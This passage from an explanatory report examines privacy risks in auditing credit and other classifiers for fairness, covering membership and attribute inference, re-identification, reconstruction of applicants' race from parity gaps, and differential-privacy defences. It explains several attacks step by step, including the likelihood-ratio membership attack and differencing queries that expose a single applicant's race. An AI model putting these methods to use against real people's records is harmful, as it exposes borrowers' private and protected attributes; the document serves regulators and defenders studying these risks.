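| Adult dataset, parity gap | 17.2 | 191 | 77 | 100% | 100% |
| California 2018, parity gap | 9.2 | 2,349 | 708 | 75% | 100% |
| California 2018, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 2,711 | 3,329 | 70% | 95% |
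| Adult dataset, equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 | 2,512 | 20% | 100% |

The auditor needed fewer than 200 queries, instead of 4,000, to detect a blatant violation. The savings were smaller for cases closer to the tolerance, and many of those runs ended without a verdict, including 80% of those in the last row. The auditor rarely reached a wrong verdict. With a full sample, it got these cases right nearly every time, so the main drawback of stopping early is that more runs end without a verdict.

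Access to raw scores, a form of grey-box access, cut the number of queries needed for the California parity gap by more than two thirds. It brought no consistent benefit for equal opportunity, and in the California case it made that audit less conclusive. Raw scores also call for caution because an average difference in scores is not the same as a difference in decisions. More access to the model's outputs can reduce the number of people whose data the auditor uses, but only for some questions.

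The lender's 10-point gap exceeds a 5-point tolerance by about as much as the California network's gap did, and minority applicants make up a much smaller share of the lender's pool than women do of the census data. A regulator using this method on randomly drawn applications should expect to review several thousand of the lender's 10,000 before reaching a verdict.

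## What can a classifier's answers reveal about the people in its training data?

An auditor with query access doesn't see the training data, but the classifier's answers depend on it. From those answers, an attacker may be able to tell that a particular person's record was in the training data (membership inference) or guess an unknown characteristic of that person (attribute inference). The attacker could be a curious official, anyone else who can query the classifier, or a thief who takes the audit's logs.

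Membership in the training data can itself be sensitive. A record in the lender's training data shows only that someone once borrowed there, which many people wouldn't mind others knowing. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (Chang and Shokri, 2020) gives the more serious example of software that predicts reoffending, where being in the training data means that the person has committed a crime.

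### How membership inference works

A sufficiently flexible classifier fits the quirks of individual training records along with the general pattern. It then gives the correct outcome for the people in those records a higher probability than it would have without their data. Researchers call this probability the classifier's confidence.

Shokri and colleagues turned the difference in confidence into a practical attack in 2017. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes how the attacker trains several imitations of the target, called shadow models, on data the attacker controls. Since the attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, they can train another program to recognise the patterns of confidence typical of training records, and then apply it to the real classifier's answers.

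A classifier's high confidence about a person is only weak evidence that it learned from her record. An applicant with a large salary and no debts is an easy case, and the classifier will be confident about her whether or not her record was in the training data. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues addressed this with the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which compares the classifier's answer about a person with other models' answers about her. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps. They would work as follows for a borrower who defaulted on a loan although her finances looked sound.

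1. The attacker trains many reference models on random samples of similar loans. About half of the samples include her record.
2. The attacker asks each model for the probability $p$ of what really happened, which is default, and converts it to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. These values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one curve to the models that had her record, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{in}}$, and another to the models that did not, with $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$.
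4. The attacker queries the lender's classifier about her, converts the answer to log-odds $c$, and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(c;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(c;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

Suppose a lender's classifier predicts a borrower's chance of default. Models trained without her record typically predict 27% (log-odds of −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5), and models trained with it typically predict 50% (log-odds of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.4). If the lender's classifier predicts 55%, that answer is about 20 times as likely if her record was in the training data as if it was not.

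The attacker has to know the borrower's whole application and that she defaulted. Someone who knows all that about a loan from this lender has very little left to learn. The attack is more worrying when the attacker got the same facts elsewhere, such as from a credit bureau, and doesn't know which company used them.

Researchers used to judge these attacks by how often they were right in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members. Since Carlini and colleagues' work, it has become standard to report the share of members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members, according to *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025). Suppose the lender trained its classifier on 10,000 of a region's million adults. An attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members is right 60% of the time in a balanced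 test. Across the region, it would flag 6,000 borrowers and 396,000 other people, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Another attack might find 5% of members but wrongly flag only one non-member in 10,000. It would be right about 52% of the time in the balanced test, but across the region it would flag 500 borrowers and 99 other people.

### How much do classifiers for tabular data leak?

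Niu and colleagues refined LiRA by also comparing each person's result with the results of people known to be outside the training data, which reduces false alarms about people who are easy to classify. They tested their attack on models that sorted shopping records into 100 classes. The models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and are common for data in rows and columns. The table shows the share of members that each attack found while wrongly flagging one non-member in 10,000.

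| Maximum depth of the trees | LiRA | Niu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 23.6% |
| 7 | 3.8% | 31.3% |

A credit model probably leaks less about its training data than a classifier with many classes. A classifier with 100 classes returns 100 probabilities, while a model that only approves or refuses returns one informative number, because its two probabilities add up to one. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked two-class classifiers that judged whether people in photographs were smiling. The LiRA attack correctly identified 0.6% of the photographs in the training data and wrongly flagged 0.1% of those outside it. Given 1,000 photographs of each kind, it would flag six correctly and one wrongly. Photographs are an imperfect guide to credit data, but the limit on what two classes can reveal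 applies to both.

The developer's choices also affect how much a model leaks, as the table suggests. Deeper trees, for example, can isolate individual records. Preen and Smith compared many settings for tree-based models and found that the riskiest settings on one dataset tended to be the riskiest on others. They found no correlation between a model's accuracy and its leakage, so a lender may be able to avoid leaky settings without losing accuracy.

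Companies have also begun to use tabular foundation models, which a developer trains once on other data. The company then supplies its own records as examples whenever it wants predictions. The model's answers can still reveal which records the company supplied. *TabPATE* (2026) reports such leakage in every setting tested, including one in which the attacker saw only the model's decisions. In tests on maternal health records, *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) found that some records were highly vulnerable.

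### Guessing a hidden characteristic

Suppose an attacker knows that a borrower defaulted and knows everything in her application except her income. The attacker can submit the application several times, changing only the income, and record the probability of default that the classifier outputs each time. The attacker then weights each probability by how common that income is, and the income with the highest result is the best guess.

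Model inversion is a broader name for working backwards from a model's outputs to its inputs. For example, in 2014 Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, based on a patient's background, medical history and genes. They could use the model to guess a patient's genetic markers from the patient's actual dose and some basic details.

This guess about a patient's genes may not be a leak, because the genes affect the dose and the model captures that medical fact. The same guess would work for a patient who wasn't in the study, so withdrawing one's record from the training data would be no protection. Jayaraman and Evans tested this objection in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) by comparing attackers who could use a model with attackers who had no model but knew just as much about the population. Query access rarely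 revealed anything that the second group couldn't work out. But access to the model's inner workings let attackers reliably identify some people with a sensitive characteristic whom population statistics would have missed.

Tian and colleagues found that an attacker who saw only the smile classifier's output guessed a person's gender correctly 56.5% of the time. With the numbers that the classifier computes internally from each photograph, accuracy rose to 83.4%. Some of that accuracy surely reflects general knowledge about faces, since anyone with the photographs could guess gender by looking at them.

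The objection is right about what causes the exposure, but the guess can still do harm. An official who used a lender's classifier to guess applicants' ethnicity could hurt them whether or not the lender had trained on their records. The objection still matters to a regulator choosing between forms of access, because it implies that query access adds little to this danger if the attacker already has good population data.

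### Does making a classifier fairer make it leak more?

A regulator that finds discrimination will probably tell the company to correct its classifier, and the correction may change what the classifier reveals. Chang and Shokri tested this on records of law students, bank customers and criminal defendants. They trained decision trees on half of each dataset, with and without a constraint that pushed the classifier towards equalized odds. They then tried to infer which records had been used for training, separately for each subgroup defined by a protected attribute and the true outcome. The table gives the attack's average accuracy over 20 runs. Random guessing would score 50%.

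| Subgroup | Share of dataset | Ordinary classifier | Fairness-constrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| White law students, unfavourable outcome | 2.7% | 71.1% | 81.8% |
| Non-white law students, unfavourable outcome | 2.3% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| White law students, favourable outcome | 81.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% |
| Bank customers under 25, favourable outcome | 0.7% | 64.5% | 70.7% |

The increase was greatest for white law students with the unfavourable outcome. The constraint raised the classifier's accuracy on these students from 43.4% to 54.3% if they were in the training data, but only from 10.8% to 11.8% if they were not. The classifier had met the fairness target mostly by memorising individuals. Shallower trees could memorise less. With a maximum depth of five, the attack's accuracy on this subgroup rose from 56.1% to 58.3%, while with a depth of 15 it rose from 87.4% to 95.5%.

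Chang and Shokri conclude that fairness reduces privacy, and that the "unprivileged" lose the most. They use that word for the subgroup on which the ordinary classifier is least accurate, which in the law school data is a small part of the white majority. Their figures therefore don't show that fairness constraints always expose ethnic minorities most. Chang and Shokri also assume a very capable attacker, because they set the attack's thresholds using knowledge of who was in the training data.

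Tian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with neural networks. They used photographs of faces and made one gender nine times as common as the other in the training data. Their main fairness method blends examples from different groups during training. For a classifier that detects smiles, it reduced the accuracy of a standard membership attack from 59.8% to 53.2%, and the accuracy of guessing gender from the output from 56.5% to 47.5%, no better than chance. On another set of faces, membership inference accuracy hardly changed, from 63.6% to 63.3%. They attribute the improvement to the fairness methods making the classifiers less confident about most people in the training data.

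The two findings are largely compatible. Tian and colleagues report averages over everyone, whereas Chang and Shokri look at each subgroup, and a method that protects most people can still expose a few. The techniques also differ. Blending examples makes it harder for a model to memorise individuals, but requiring equal error rates on the training data can encourage memorisation. The two papers disagree about whether fairness generally reduces privacy, and later evidence suggests that it does not. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, tested five fairness methods on six real tabular datasets and found no uniform effect. One method closely related to Chang and Shokri's generally reduced leakage in random forests, which combine many trees, but did poorly with single trees and neural networks.

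Suleymanov and colleagues found that the smallest subgroups were consistently the most exposed, with or without a fairness method. This is because each record has more influence in a smaller group. For example, if a classifier learned only an average for each group, one record among 1,000 minority borrowers would move its group's average nine times as far as a similar record among 9,000 majority borrowers. For more realistic classifiers, the researchers derive the same relationship, with a record's influence on its own score roughly proportional to $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the number of training records from the group. The derivation assumes that each group's records mainly affect how the classifier treats that group.

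An attack's average accuracy may understate how much a classifier leaks about its training data. In *Exposing Hidden Vulnerabilities*, Purkait, Brighton and Keuleers (2025) measured leakage on the same law school, bank and COMPAS data at low false positive rates, and found that standard attacks underestimated it, especially for sensitive subgroups.

Correcting a classifier creates another risk if someone can query it both before and after the change. Tian and colleagues found that the correction affects the scores of members and non-members of the training data differently, so the change in a person's score helps show whether that person is a member. With answers from both versions of the smile classifier, an attacker guessed gender correctly 75.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% from the original version alone. The gain for membership inference was small, from 59.8% to 60.6%. A regulator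 that orders a correction and then repeats its audit will have both sets of answers in its logs.

### Queries compared with the records themselves

If a regulator asks for the training data instead, the company will usually pseudonymise it first by replacing names with codes. This often fails for the same reason that deleting names failed to protect the Massachusetts medical records. Suppose the lender's file on 10,000 people covers 50 ages, two sexes and 100 postcodes, which makes 10,000 possible combinations. If each combination were equally likely, about 37% of people would have one that nobody else in the file shared. Adding four marital statuses and zero to four dependants would make 200,000 combinations, and about 95% of people would be unique. Real people cluster in some combinations, which lowers these figures, but real loan files also have many more columns.

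People can be re-identified even in a file that covers only part of the population. A match in such a file could be someone else with the same details, but in 2019 Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye published a statistical model that estimates how likely a match is to be correct, even when the file is very incomplete. They calculated that 15 demographic characteristics would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

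Re-identification also reveals far more than a query attack does. An official who recognises a neighbour's age, postcode and family in the lender's file can read her income, her debts and whether she defaulted. To use membership inference, the official would already need to know most of those details, and would learn only that the lender had trained its classifier on her record, and could be wrong about that.

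### What could someone do with a few thousand logged queries?

Membership inference does not require many queries. If the classifier returns its confidence, one query per person can be enough, so 4,000 queries could cover up to 4,000 people. The attacker also needs those people's full records, including the true outcomes, and similar data to train the reference models. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) reports that attacks in practice use about as many reference records as the target's training set contains, or around twice as many in a common design. To attack a classifier trained on 10,000 loans, an outsider would therefore need 10,000 to 20,000 comparable loans with known outcomes.

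Computing power is a smaller problem for this kind of data. Preen and Smith put the usual number of reference models at 50 to 100. An ordinary computer can easily train 100 tree-based models on 10,000 loans, but training that many large neural networks would take a great deal of computing power.

A regulator's audit dataset could well contain the data needed to infer who was in the classifier's training data, and documentation of the training method would help the regulator build accurate imitations of the classifier. But the regulator would already have the applicants' financial details, so learning which of them were in the training data would add little. The query log is a more immediate danger because every query contains a person's details, which anyone who stole the log could read without attacking the classifier.

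Attacks are harder when the classifier returns only decisions. The attacker can then submit many slightly altered copies of a record and see how much has to change before the decision flips. If this takes 100 queries per person, an attacker limited to 4,000 queries could test only 40 people, and the company would notice the long runs of near-identical applications. Raw scores reduced the number of queries needed in Pitsiorlas and colleagues' parity-gap test on California data, but they also contain the information that membership inference uses. Unless the reduction is large, a regulator that wants to protect past borrowers should ask for decisions or rounded scores.

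*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that membership inference attacks generally pose no significant threat under realistic conditions, and suggests relaxing privacy rules for predictive models. The first conclusion seems right for most people in the training data of a simple credit model. But relaxing the rules goes too far, because small groups and unusual borrowers face a higher risk, and better attacks may be possible. Haghifam and colleagues proved that, in a simple setting where a program publishes averages, an attacker sometimes needs many more reference records than the program used. Existing attacks aren't designed to benefit from so much data, so tests that use them may understate what an attacker with that many records could do.

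A regulator also can't easily check the risk from outside. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) explains that the most reliable test involves retraining the model hundreds or thousands of times, with and without particular records. Testing a finished model takes less computation but can give misleading results. If the people known to be in the training data are last year's borrowers and those known not to be in it are this year's applicants, an attack may appear to succeed just because the two years differ.

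The company is better placed to run these tests, and Preen and Smith suggest starting with some that need little computation. For a decision tree, the company can check whether any final branch is based on only a few people, just as statistical offices refuse to publish table cells with very small counts. A model that fails probably reveals information about people in its training data and needs correcting before anyone outside the company queries it, but passing doesn't prove that a model is safe.

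## Can fairness statistics alone reveal a person's race or sex?

Fairness statistics can reveal a person's race or sex if whoever receives them also chooses the classifiers. Lenders often keep protected attributes from their model developers. A compliance team holds that data, and the developers may ask it only for summary measures, such as a candidate model's parity gap. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2023) showed that developers can use these gaps to work out the race or sex of a chosen applicant, or of everyone in the test data. The same can happen when an outside auditor holds the attributes and reports gaps to the company.

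### Comparing two models that differ on one applicant

Suppose the lender's developers submit their current model, and the compliance team reports a gap of 10 percentage points. The developers then submit a second model that makes the same 10,000 decisions, except that it approves one woman whom the current model refuses. If she belongs to the majority, that group's approval rate rises by 1/9,000 and the gap grows by about 0.011 points. If she belongs to the minority, its approval rate rises by 1/1,000 and the gap shrinks by 0.1 points. The developers can therefore tell her group from whether the gap grows or shrinks. Privacy researchers call this technique differencing.

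A developer could also learn her group with one query, by submitting a model that approves only her. The gap would be either 1/9,000 or −1/1,000, depending on her group, which also reveals the group's size. A compliance team would probably question a model that refused 9,999 people, but it has little reason to question two ordinary models with almost the same accuracy.

Vaguer answers give limited protection. If the team reports the size of the gap but not its direction, Hamman and colleagues show that developers can still sort the applicants into two groups, and the smaller one is usually the minority. Even a pass-or-fail answer can reveal who belongs to which group. Suppose the limit is 5 points and the developers have a model that fails. They approve more of the refused applicants, one at a time, until the answer changes to a pass. Approving a majority applicant widens the gap, so the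 last person they added must belong to the minority. They then replace that person with other refused applicants, one at a time. Each pass identifies a member of the minority, and each fail a member of the majority.

In *A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed that a third party hold the demographic data and help a company train fair models without revealing it. Two of them, Hu and Lan, later found a weakness in this design, which they described in *Inference Attack and Defense on the Distributed Private Fair Machine Learning Framework*. The third party tells the company whether each successive model is fair, and the company can search for an assignment of demographic attributes that fits all the answers.

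Even a single verdict can help developers infer applicants' race if they already have rough guesses. Suppose they have guessed every applicant's race from surnames and addresses, and under those guesses the final model has a gap of 20 points. If the compliance team has certified that the gap is below 5 points, some guesses must be wrong, and the developers can switch the ones they were least sure of until the gap falls below 5. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, found that such corrections improved guesses about people in the training data on three datasets and for four measures of fairness. A regulator's public finding that a lender passed therefore reveals a little about individuals, though mainly to someone who could already guess their race fairly well.

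### Recovering everyone's group

To find everyone's race, the developers can treat each reported gap as an equation. Let $h_i(x_j)$ be 1 if model $i$ approves applicant $j$ and 0 if it refuses. With $N_1$ people in the majority and $N_0$ in the minority, the gap of model $i$ is

$$\text{gap}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_i(x_j)\,v_j, \qquad v_j=\begin{cases}1/N_1 & \text{if } j \text{ is in the majority}\\ -1/N_0 & \text{if } j \text{ is in the minority.}\end{cases}$$

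The developers know every $h_i(x_j)$ because they built the models, and the compliance team supplies the gaps, so only the $n$ values of $v_j$ are unknown. With $n$ models whose lists of decisions are linearly independent (no list is a weighted sum of the others), the equations have exactly one solution, and the sign of each $v_j$ gives that applicant's group. The developers can produce such models by starting with one good model and reversing its decision on a different applicant each time.

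This would take 10,000 queries for the lender, which a compliance team might notice. Hamman and colleagues reduce the number with compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique for recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of them are zero. The developers first work out what each gap would be if every applicant were in the majority. The difference between that figure and the reported gap comes entirely from the minority applicants, so the unknown list has 1,000 entries that aren't zero and 9,000 that are. Many lists fit the answers, and the developers choose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which a computer can find quickly.

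This requires on the order of $N_0\log(n/N_0)$ queries. For the lender, that is 1,000 × ln 10, or about 2,300, before a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. Exposing every member of a smaller minority takes fewer queries. For a minority of 100 among 10,000 applicants, the same formula gives about 460.

The models have to differ from one another more or less at random. Models that approved people by coin toss would work, but no lender would consider using them, so the developers take a good model and add a small random number to each applicant's score. The compliance team then has to calculate the gap from average scores, not from approvals and refusals.

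Gaps in average scores are also dangerous because one answer can reveal the race or sex of several people. Suppose the developers raise the scores of three applicants by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Each of the eight possible combinations of groups changes the gap by a different amount, so a sufficiently precise answer reveals which group each applicant belongs to.

A similar trick worked in a 2017 contest on the website Kaggle, where entrants sorted cervical scans into three categories. They could check their overall error score on the 512 test images up to five times a day. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) describes choosing his guesses so that every possible combination of answers for up to six images at a time would produce a different score. He learned the correct category of every image in fewer than 100 queries and reached fourth place out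 of 848 without training a classifier.

### Too many accurate answers

The attack on parity gaps is a case of an older result about databases. If the developers know the sizes of the groups and the total number of approvals $T$, they can convert the lender's gap into a count:

$$\text{approved minority applicants} = 900\left(\frac{T}{9{,}000}-\text{gap}\right).$$

With 5,900 approvals and a gap of 0.1, this correctly gives 500. So a developer who submits a model is in effect picking a set of people and asking how many belong to the minority.

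Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, studied questions of this kind. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) presents Dinur and Nissim's argument for an attacker who knows everything about each person except one secret, and who gets only approximate counts. Suppose the attacker asks about every possible set of people, and every answer is within $E$ of the true count. Then any guess whose counts are within $E$ of all the answers is wrong about at most $4E$ people. If it were wrong about more, it would make more than $2E$ mistakes of one kind, for example by placing minority applicants in the majority. The attacker has asked about the set of exactly those applicants. The true minority count for that set is more than $2E$ and the guess implies zero, so no answer can be within $E$ of both.

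For the lender, an error of 50 people in the count changes the gap by 5.6 points. Even with answers that rough, the attacker would be wrong about at most 200 of the 10,000 applicants, while someone who assumed everyone was in the majority would be wrong about 1,000. Nobody could ask all $2^{10{,}000}$ questions, but Dinur and Nissim also found a fast attack that needs only about as many random questions as there are people, provided the errors are well below $\sqrt{n}$. Here $\sqrt{n}$ is 100 people, or 11 points in the gap. Leaving constants aside, a compliance team that answered some 10,000 random queries would have to add an error to each gap about as large as the gap itself to defeat that attack.

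Some of the people who wrote that account also reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial system meant to prevent this. Diffix adds more noise for each condition in a question, so a question that lists a lender's clients one by one gets a very noisy answer. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* describes this as the main obstacle to the attack. A developer who submits models to a compliance team doesn't face this obstacle, because the model's decisions already pick out the set of people.

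### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a set of answers, whatever attack they use. The definition compares two neighbouring datasets, $D$ and $D'$, which usually differ in the data of one person. A procedure $M$ that adds random noise satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all such pairs and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

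Hamman and colleagues treat two datasets as neighbours when they differ only in one person's protected attribute, because the developers already have the rest of each person's data. Their privacy guarantee therefore hides an applicant's race from the developers, but it would not protect her income if the lender published the same fairness statistics.

The number ε limits how far the answers can shift someone's belief. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an applicant belongs to the minority, which is odds of 1 to 9. Answers with a total ε of 1 can multiply those odds by at most $e$, or about 2.7, which raises the chance to at most 23%. With a total ε of 5, the chance could reach 94%, and with 10 it could exceed 99.9%.

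Each further answer adds to the total, so people speak of a privacy budget. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) gives the example of ten analyses of the same data, each at ε = 0.1, which together use up a budget of 1. The text was a draft for NIST, the American standards agency, which issued a final version in 2025. Near and Darais describe a budget of 1 or less as strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values up to 20, but experiments suggest that values near the top of that range don't always protect people.

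Differential privacy doesn't stop developers from guessing race in other ways. If nearly everyone in an applicant's neighbourhood belongs to the minority, a developer can guess that the applicant does too, without any information from the compliance team. The guarantee also offers no protection if someone steals the original records.

### How much noise a parity gap needs

The most familiar way to satisfy the definition is the Laplace mechanism. It adds random noise with an average size of $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$, the global sensitivity, is the most that changing one person's attribute could change the answers in any possible dataset. For a parity gap, $\Delta$ is large. If a minority has two people, one approved and one refused, changing the refused person's record to "majority" raises the minority's approval rate from 50% to 100%. Over all datasets of $n$ people with at least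 one minority member, the sensitivity of a single gap is $\frac12+\frac1{n-1}$. At ε = 1, the lender's compliance team would have to add noise averaging about 50 percentage points to a gap of 10 points.

But the lender has 1,000 minority applicants. Changing one person's race can move the lender's gap by at most 1/9,001 + 1/1,000, or about 0.11 percentage points. The team can't simply set the noise by this local figure, because the amount of noise would then depend on the secret data and could reveal something about it.

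Hamman and colleagues' method, Attribute-Conceal, uses a compromise called smooth sensitivity, which Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith introduced in 2007. It takes into account every dataset that could result from changing people's attributes, but gives less weight to datasets that require more changes. For $m$ queries, the smooth sensitivity is

$$\Delta^{\text{smooth}}=\max\left(\frac{m}{N_1+1}+\frac{m}{N_0},\;\; e^{-\varepsilon(N_0-2)/(6m)}\left(\frac{m}{n-1}+\frac{m}{2}\right)\right).$$

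The left-hand expression is the sensitivity of the actual data. The right-hand expression is the worst-case sensitivity, discounted because 998 of the lender's minority applicants would have to change groups for it to occur. The compliance team multiplies $6\Delta^{\text{smooth}}/\varepsilon$ by a random number from a standard Cauchy distribution and adds the result to each gap. The table shows the lender's noise scale at a total ε of 1.

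| Number of queries | Laplace mechanism | Attribute-Conceal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 0.67 points |
| 10 | 500 points | 6.7 points |
| 50 | 2,500 points | 540 points |

Attribute-Conceal is usable for a single query. Half of the answers would be within 0.67 points of the truth, but the Cauchy distribution occasionally produces extreme values, so about one answer in 25 would be off by more than 10 points. With ten queries, more than a third of the answers would be off by more than the gap itself. By 50 queries, the reduction from the worst case is too small to help, and the answers are useless.

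A compliance team can reduce the noise by accepting a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows a small probability δ that the protection fails. Hamman and colleagues provide a version of this kind that also uses less erratic noise. If δ is one in 100,000 and ε is just under 1, the noise scale for ten queries falls from 6.7 points to about 2.2. The team could also add noise to the counts behind the gap. For a lender of this size, that would take less noise than Attribute-Conceal, because one person's race changes each count by at most one.

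All these methods give the least accurate answers for small groups, on which an auditor already has the least data. If only 100 of the 10,000 applicants belonged to the minority, Attribute-Conceal would need noise with a scale of about 6 points for a single query. When NIST published its final guidelines, Gary Howarth, a scientist at the agency, made the general point that small groups stand out more, so protecting them may take more noise.

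### Tests on real data

Hamman and colleagues tested the attack and the defence on the Adult dataset of American census records. They kept only the records of white and black people, about 10% of whom were black, and trained a model to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They then made 40 more models by adding random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 to each person's score. These models were still 86.2% accurate on average, so none would have looked suspicious.

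On a test set of 100 people, the gaps of 40 models were enough to recover everyone's race. With 1,000 people, it took 400 models. In the table, query error is the average difference between the reported gap and the true one. Recovery is the share of people whose race the attack inferred correctly, averaged over the two groups, so guessing would score about 50%.

| People and queries | ε | Query error, Attribute-Conceal | Query error, Laplace | Recovery, Attribute-Conceal | Recovery, Laplace |
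|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 40 queries | 5 | 7.8 points | 66.0 points | 55% | 57% |
| | 10 | 1.2 points | 23.7 points | 49% | 43% |
| | 100 | 0.07 points | 2.8 points | 67% | 47% |
| | No noise | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 people, 400 queries | 5 | 14.0 points | 89.3 points | 52% | 49% |
| | 10 | 4.2 points | 21.6 points | 52% | 52% |
| | 100 | 0.02 points | 5.4 points | 55% | 49% |
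| | No noise | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The results without noise are convincing, and the attack works even when the minority group isn't tiny. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 applicants, 31% of them women, 800 queries revealed everyone's sex.

The results for the defence need more caution. With 100 people, 40 queries and ε = 100, the formula for Attribute-Conceal gives a noise scale of about 27 points, yet the reported average error is 0.07. The experiment seems to have used far less noise than the theorem requires, so a regulator shouldn't expect answers this accurate from a correct implementation. The recovery figures also come from only one attack. It did no better than guessing at ε = 10, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't rule out a better attack that could reveal someone's race with near certainty.

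### Who would do this, and what would stop them?

A developer who wanted to discriminate by race could first guess it from surnames and addresses, which are easier to use than thousands of carefully designed models. The parity gaps would mainly help correct wrong guesses about particular people. If the compliance team has only estimates of race, as is often the case at American lenders, even a perfect attack would recover only those estimates.

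The attacker may also be a well-meaning developer who, as Hu and Lan envision, infers demographic data to build fairer models. A developer may also collect the necessary answers without intending to infer anything, as in the bank lawyer's example of someone who adjusts a model and reruns the bias test 150 times. If a program automatically tried thousands of slightly different models and kept the one with the smallest gap, someone else could later extract people's race from the record it left.

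All these attacks require the developers to know who is in the audit dataset and how each of their models treats those people. Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that a compliance team could use a different test set, though it may represent the lender's applicants less well. A regulator could also use its own audit dataset, but it would have to run the lender's model on its own computers, because the lender would see any cases sent to it.

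If the team calculated every gap from a secret random half of the applicants, developers couldn't recover everyone's race, because the other half would have no effect on the answers. But Cohen and colleagues point out that this isn't real privacy protection, since the answers could still reveal everything about the people in the chosen half.

Query limits protect the whole group better than they protect any one person. A cap of 20 exact answers would stop Hamman and colleagues' method from exposing all of the lender's applicants, which would take about 2,300 queries, at least if the team rounded its answers enough to prevent Whitehill's trick. But two answers would still be enough to expose a single applicant. Daily limits are even weaker, because a patient attacker can wait, as Whitehill did.

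The team can catch some of this by keeping a log, comparing each new model with the earlier ones, and refusing to report a gap if only a few decisions have changed. The compressed sensing attack would pass this check because each of its models changes everybody's score a little, but the number of models would make it stand out. An attacker could also hide a differencing attack by changing many decisions and changing most of them back in a later model, so the team would have to check combinations of queries as well as pairs. Logs and limits make an attack easier to notice, but only noise with a fixed total budget restricts how much the answers can reveal together.

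### Do such answers break the rules?

Hamman and colleagues leave open whether a compliance team that answers these queries is helping the lender obey the law or breaking it. They distinguish leaking an attribute from inferring it. A developer who guesses an applicant's sex from her working hours uses only information the developer was allowed to see, but every answer about a gap uses the protected attributes themselves.

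How developers use the answers matters more than the American ban on asking applicants about their race, which concerns how a lender collects the information and makes exceptions for self-tests. A developer who infers a woman's race from parity gaps and lowers her score because of it discriminates as directly as one who read it in her file.

It seems most sensible to judge fairness statistics by what they reveal together. One gap calculated from 10,000 decisions reveals almost nothing about any applicant, and developers need that figure to avoid indirect discrimination. Two exact gaps for models that differ on one applicant effectively reveal her race to the developers, and the lender could hardly defend itself by saying that it had disclosed only averages. Most real testing falls between these cases, with dozens or hundreds of runs on similar models. A lender that adds noise and records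 how much of its privacy budget each run uses can at least show a regulator an upper limit on what its developers could have learned.

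## Which ways of protecting the records leave an audit reliable?

An auditor can usually trust a table of counts with a little random noise added, or a smaller sample if enough records remain. Deleting columns is more likely to make the audit unreliable, and replacing real records with synthetic ones often hides discrimination. Much of the evidence comes from Zaccour and colleagues, who ran the same audits on intact and degraded data and compared the results.

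### Two simulated audits

The first dataset covers 25,835 people whom the state of Georgia released on parole between 2013 and 2015, and the classifier predicts who will reoffend within three years. The second covers 221,702 low-income New Yorkers, and the classifier predicts who has public health insurance. Both audits test for a gap between white and black people, and the New York audit counts Native Americans in the same group as black people. Zaccour and colleagues trained each classifier on 70% of the records and used the rest, about 7,750 people in Georgia and 66,500 in New York, as the audit dataset.

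Both classifiers had fairly small racial gaps, so the researchers also made versions with large gaps. They relabelled 95% of the people with a positive prediction as members of the disadvantaged group, and the rest as members of the other group. Race in these versions therefore depends directly on the classifier's predictions. Real discrimination rarely produces such a direct link, which probably makes these large gaps unusually easy to lose when the data change.

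The auditor has one of three kinds of access:

- a confusion matrix for each group
- individual records with the classifier's predictions
- individual records without any predictions, but with knowledge of the classifier's design

In the last case the auditor uses 70% of the records to train a replica and audits the replica on the other 30%.

To measure errors, the researchers repeated each audit over 100 random divisions of the data. They used the interval that contained 95% of the estimates from the intact data as a baseline. They then checked whether an audit of degraded data would lead to the same conclusion, or would instead find a gap that didn't exist, miss a real one, or identify the wrong group as the victim. They also counted how many estimates from the degraded data fell inside the baseline interval. This test is stricter, since an estimate can fall outside the interval and still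 support the right conclusion.

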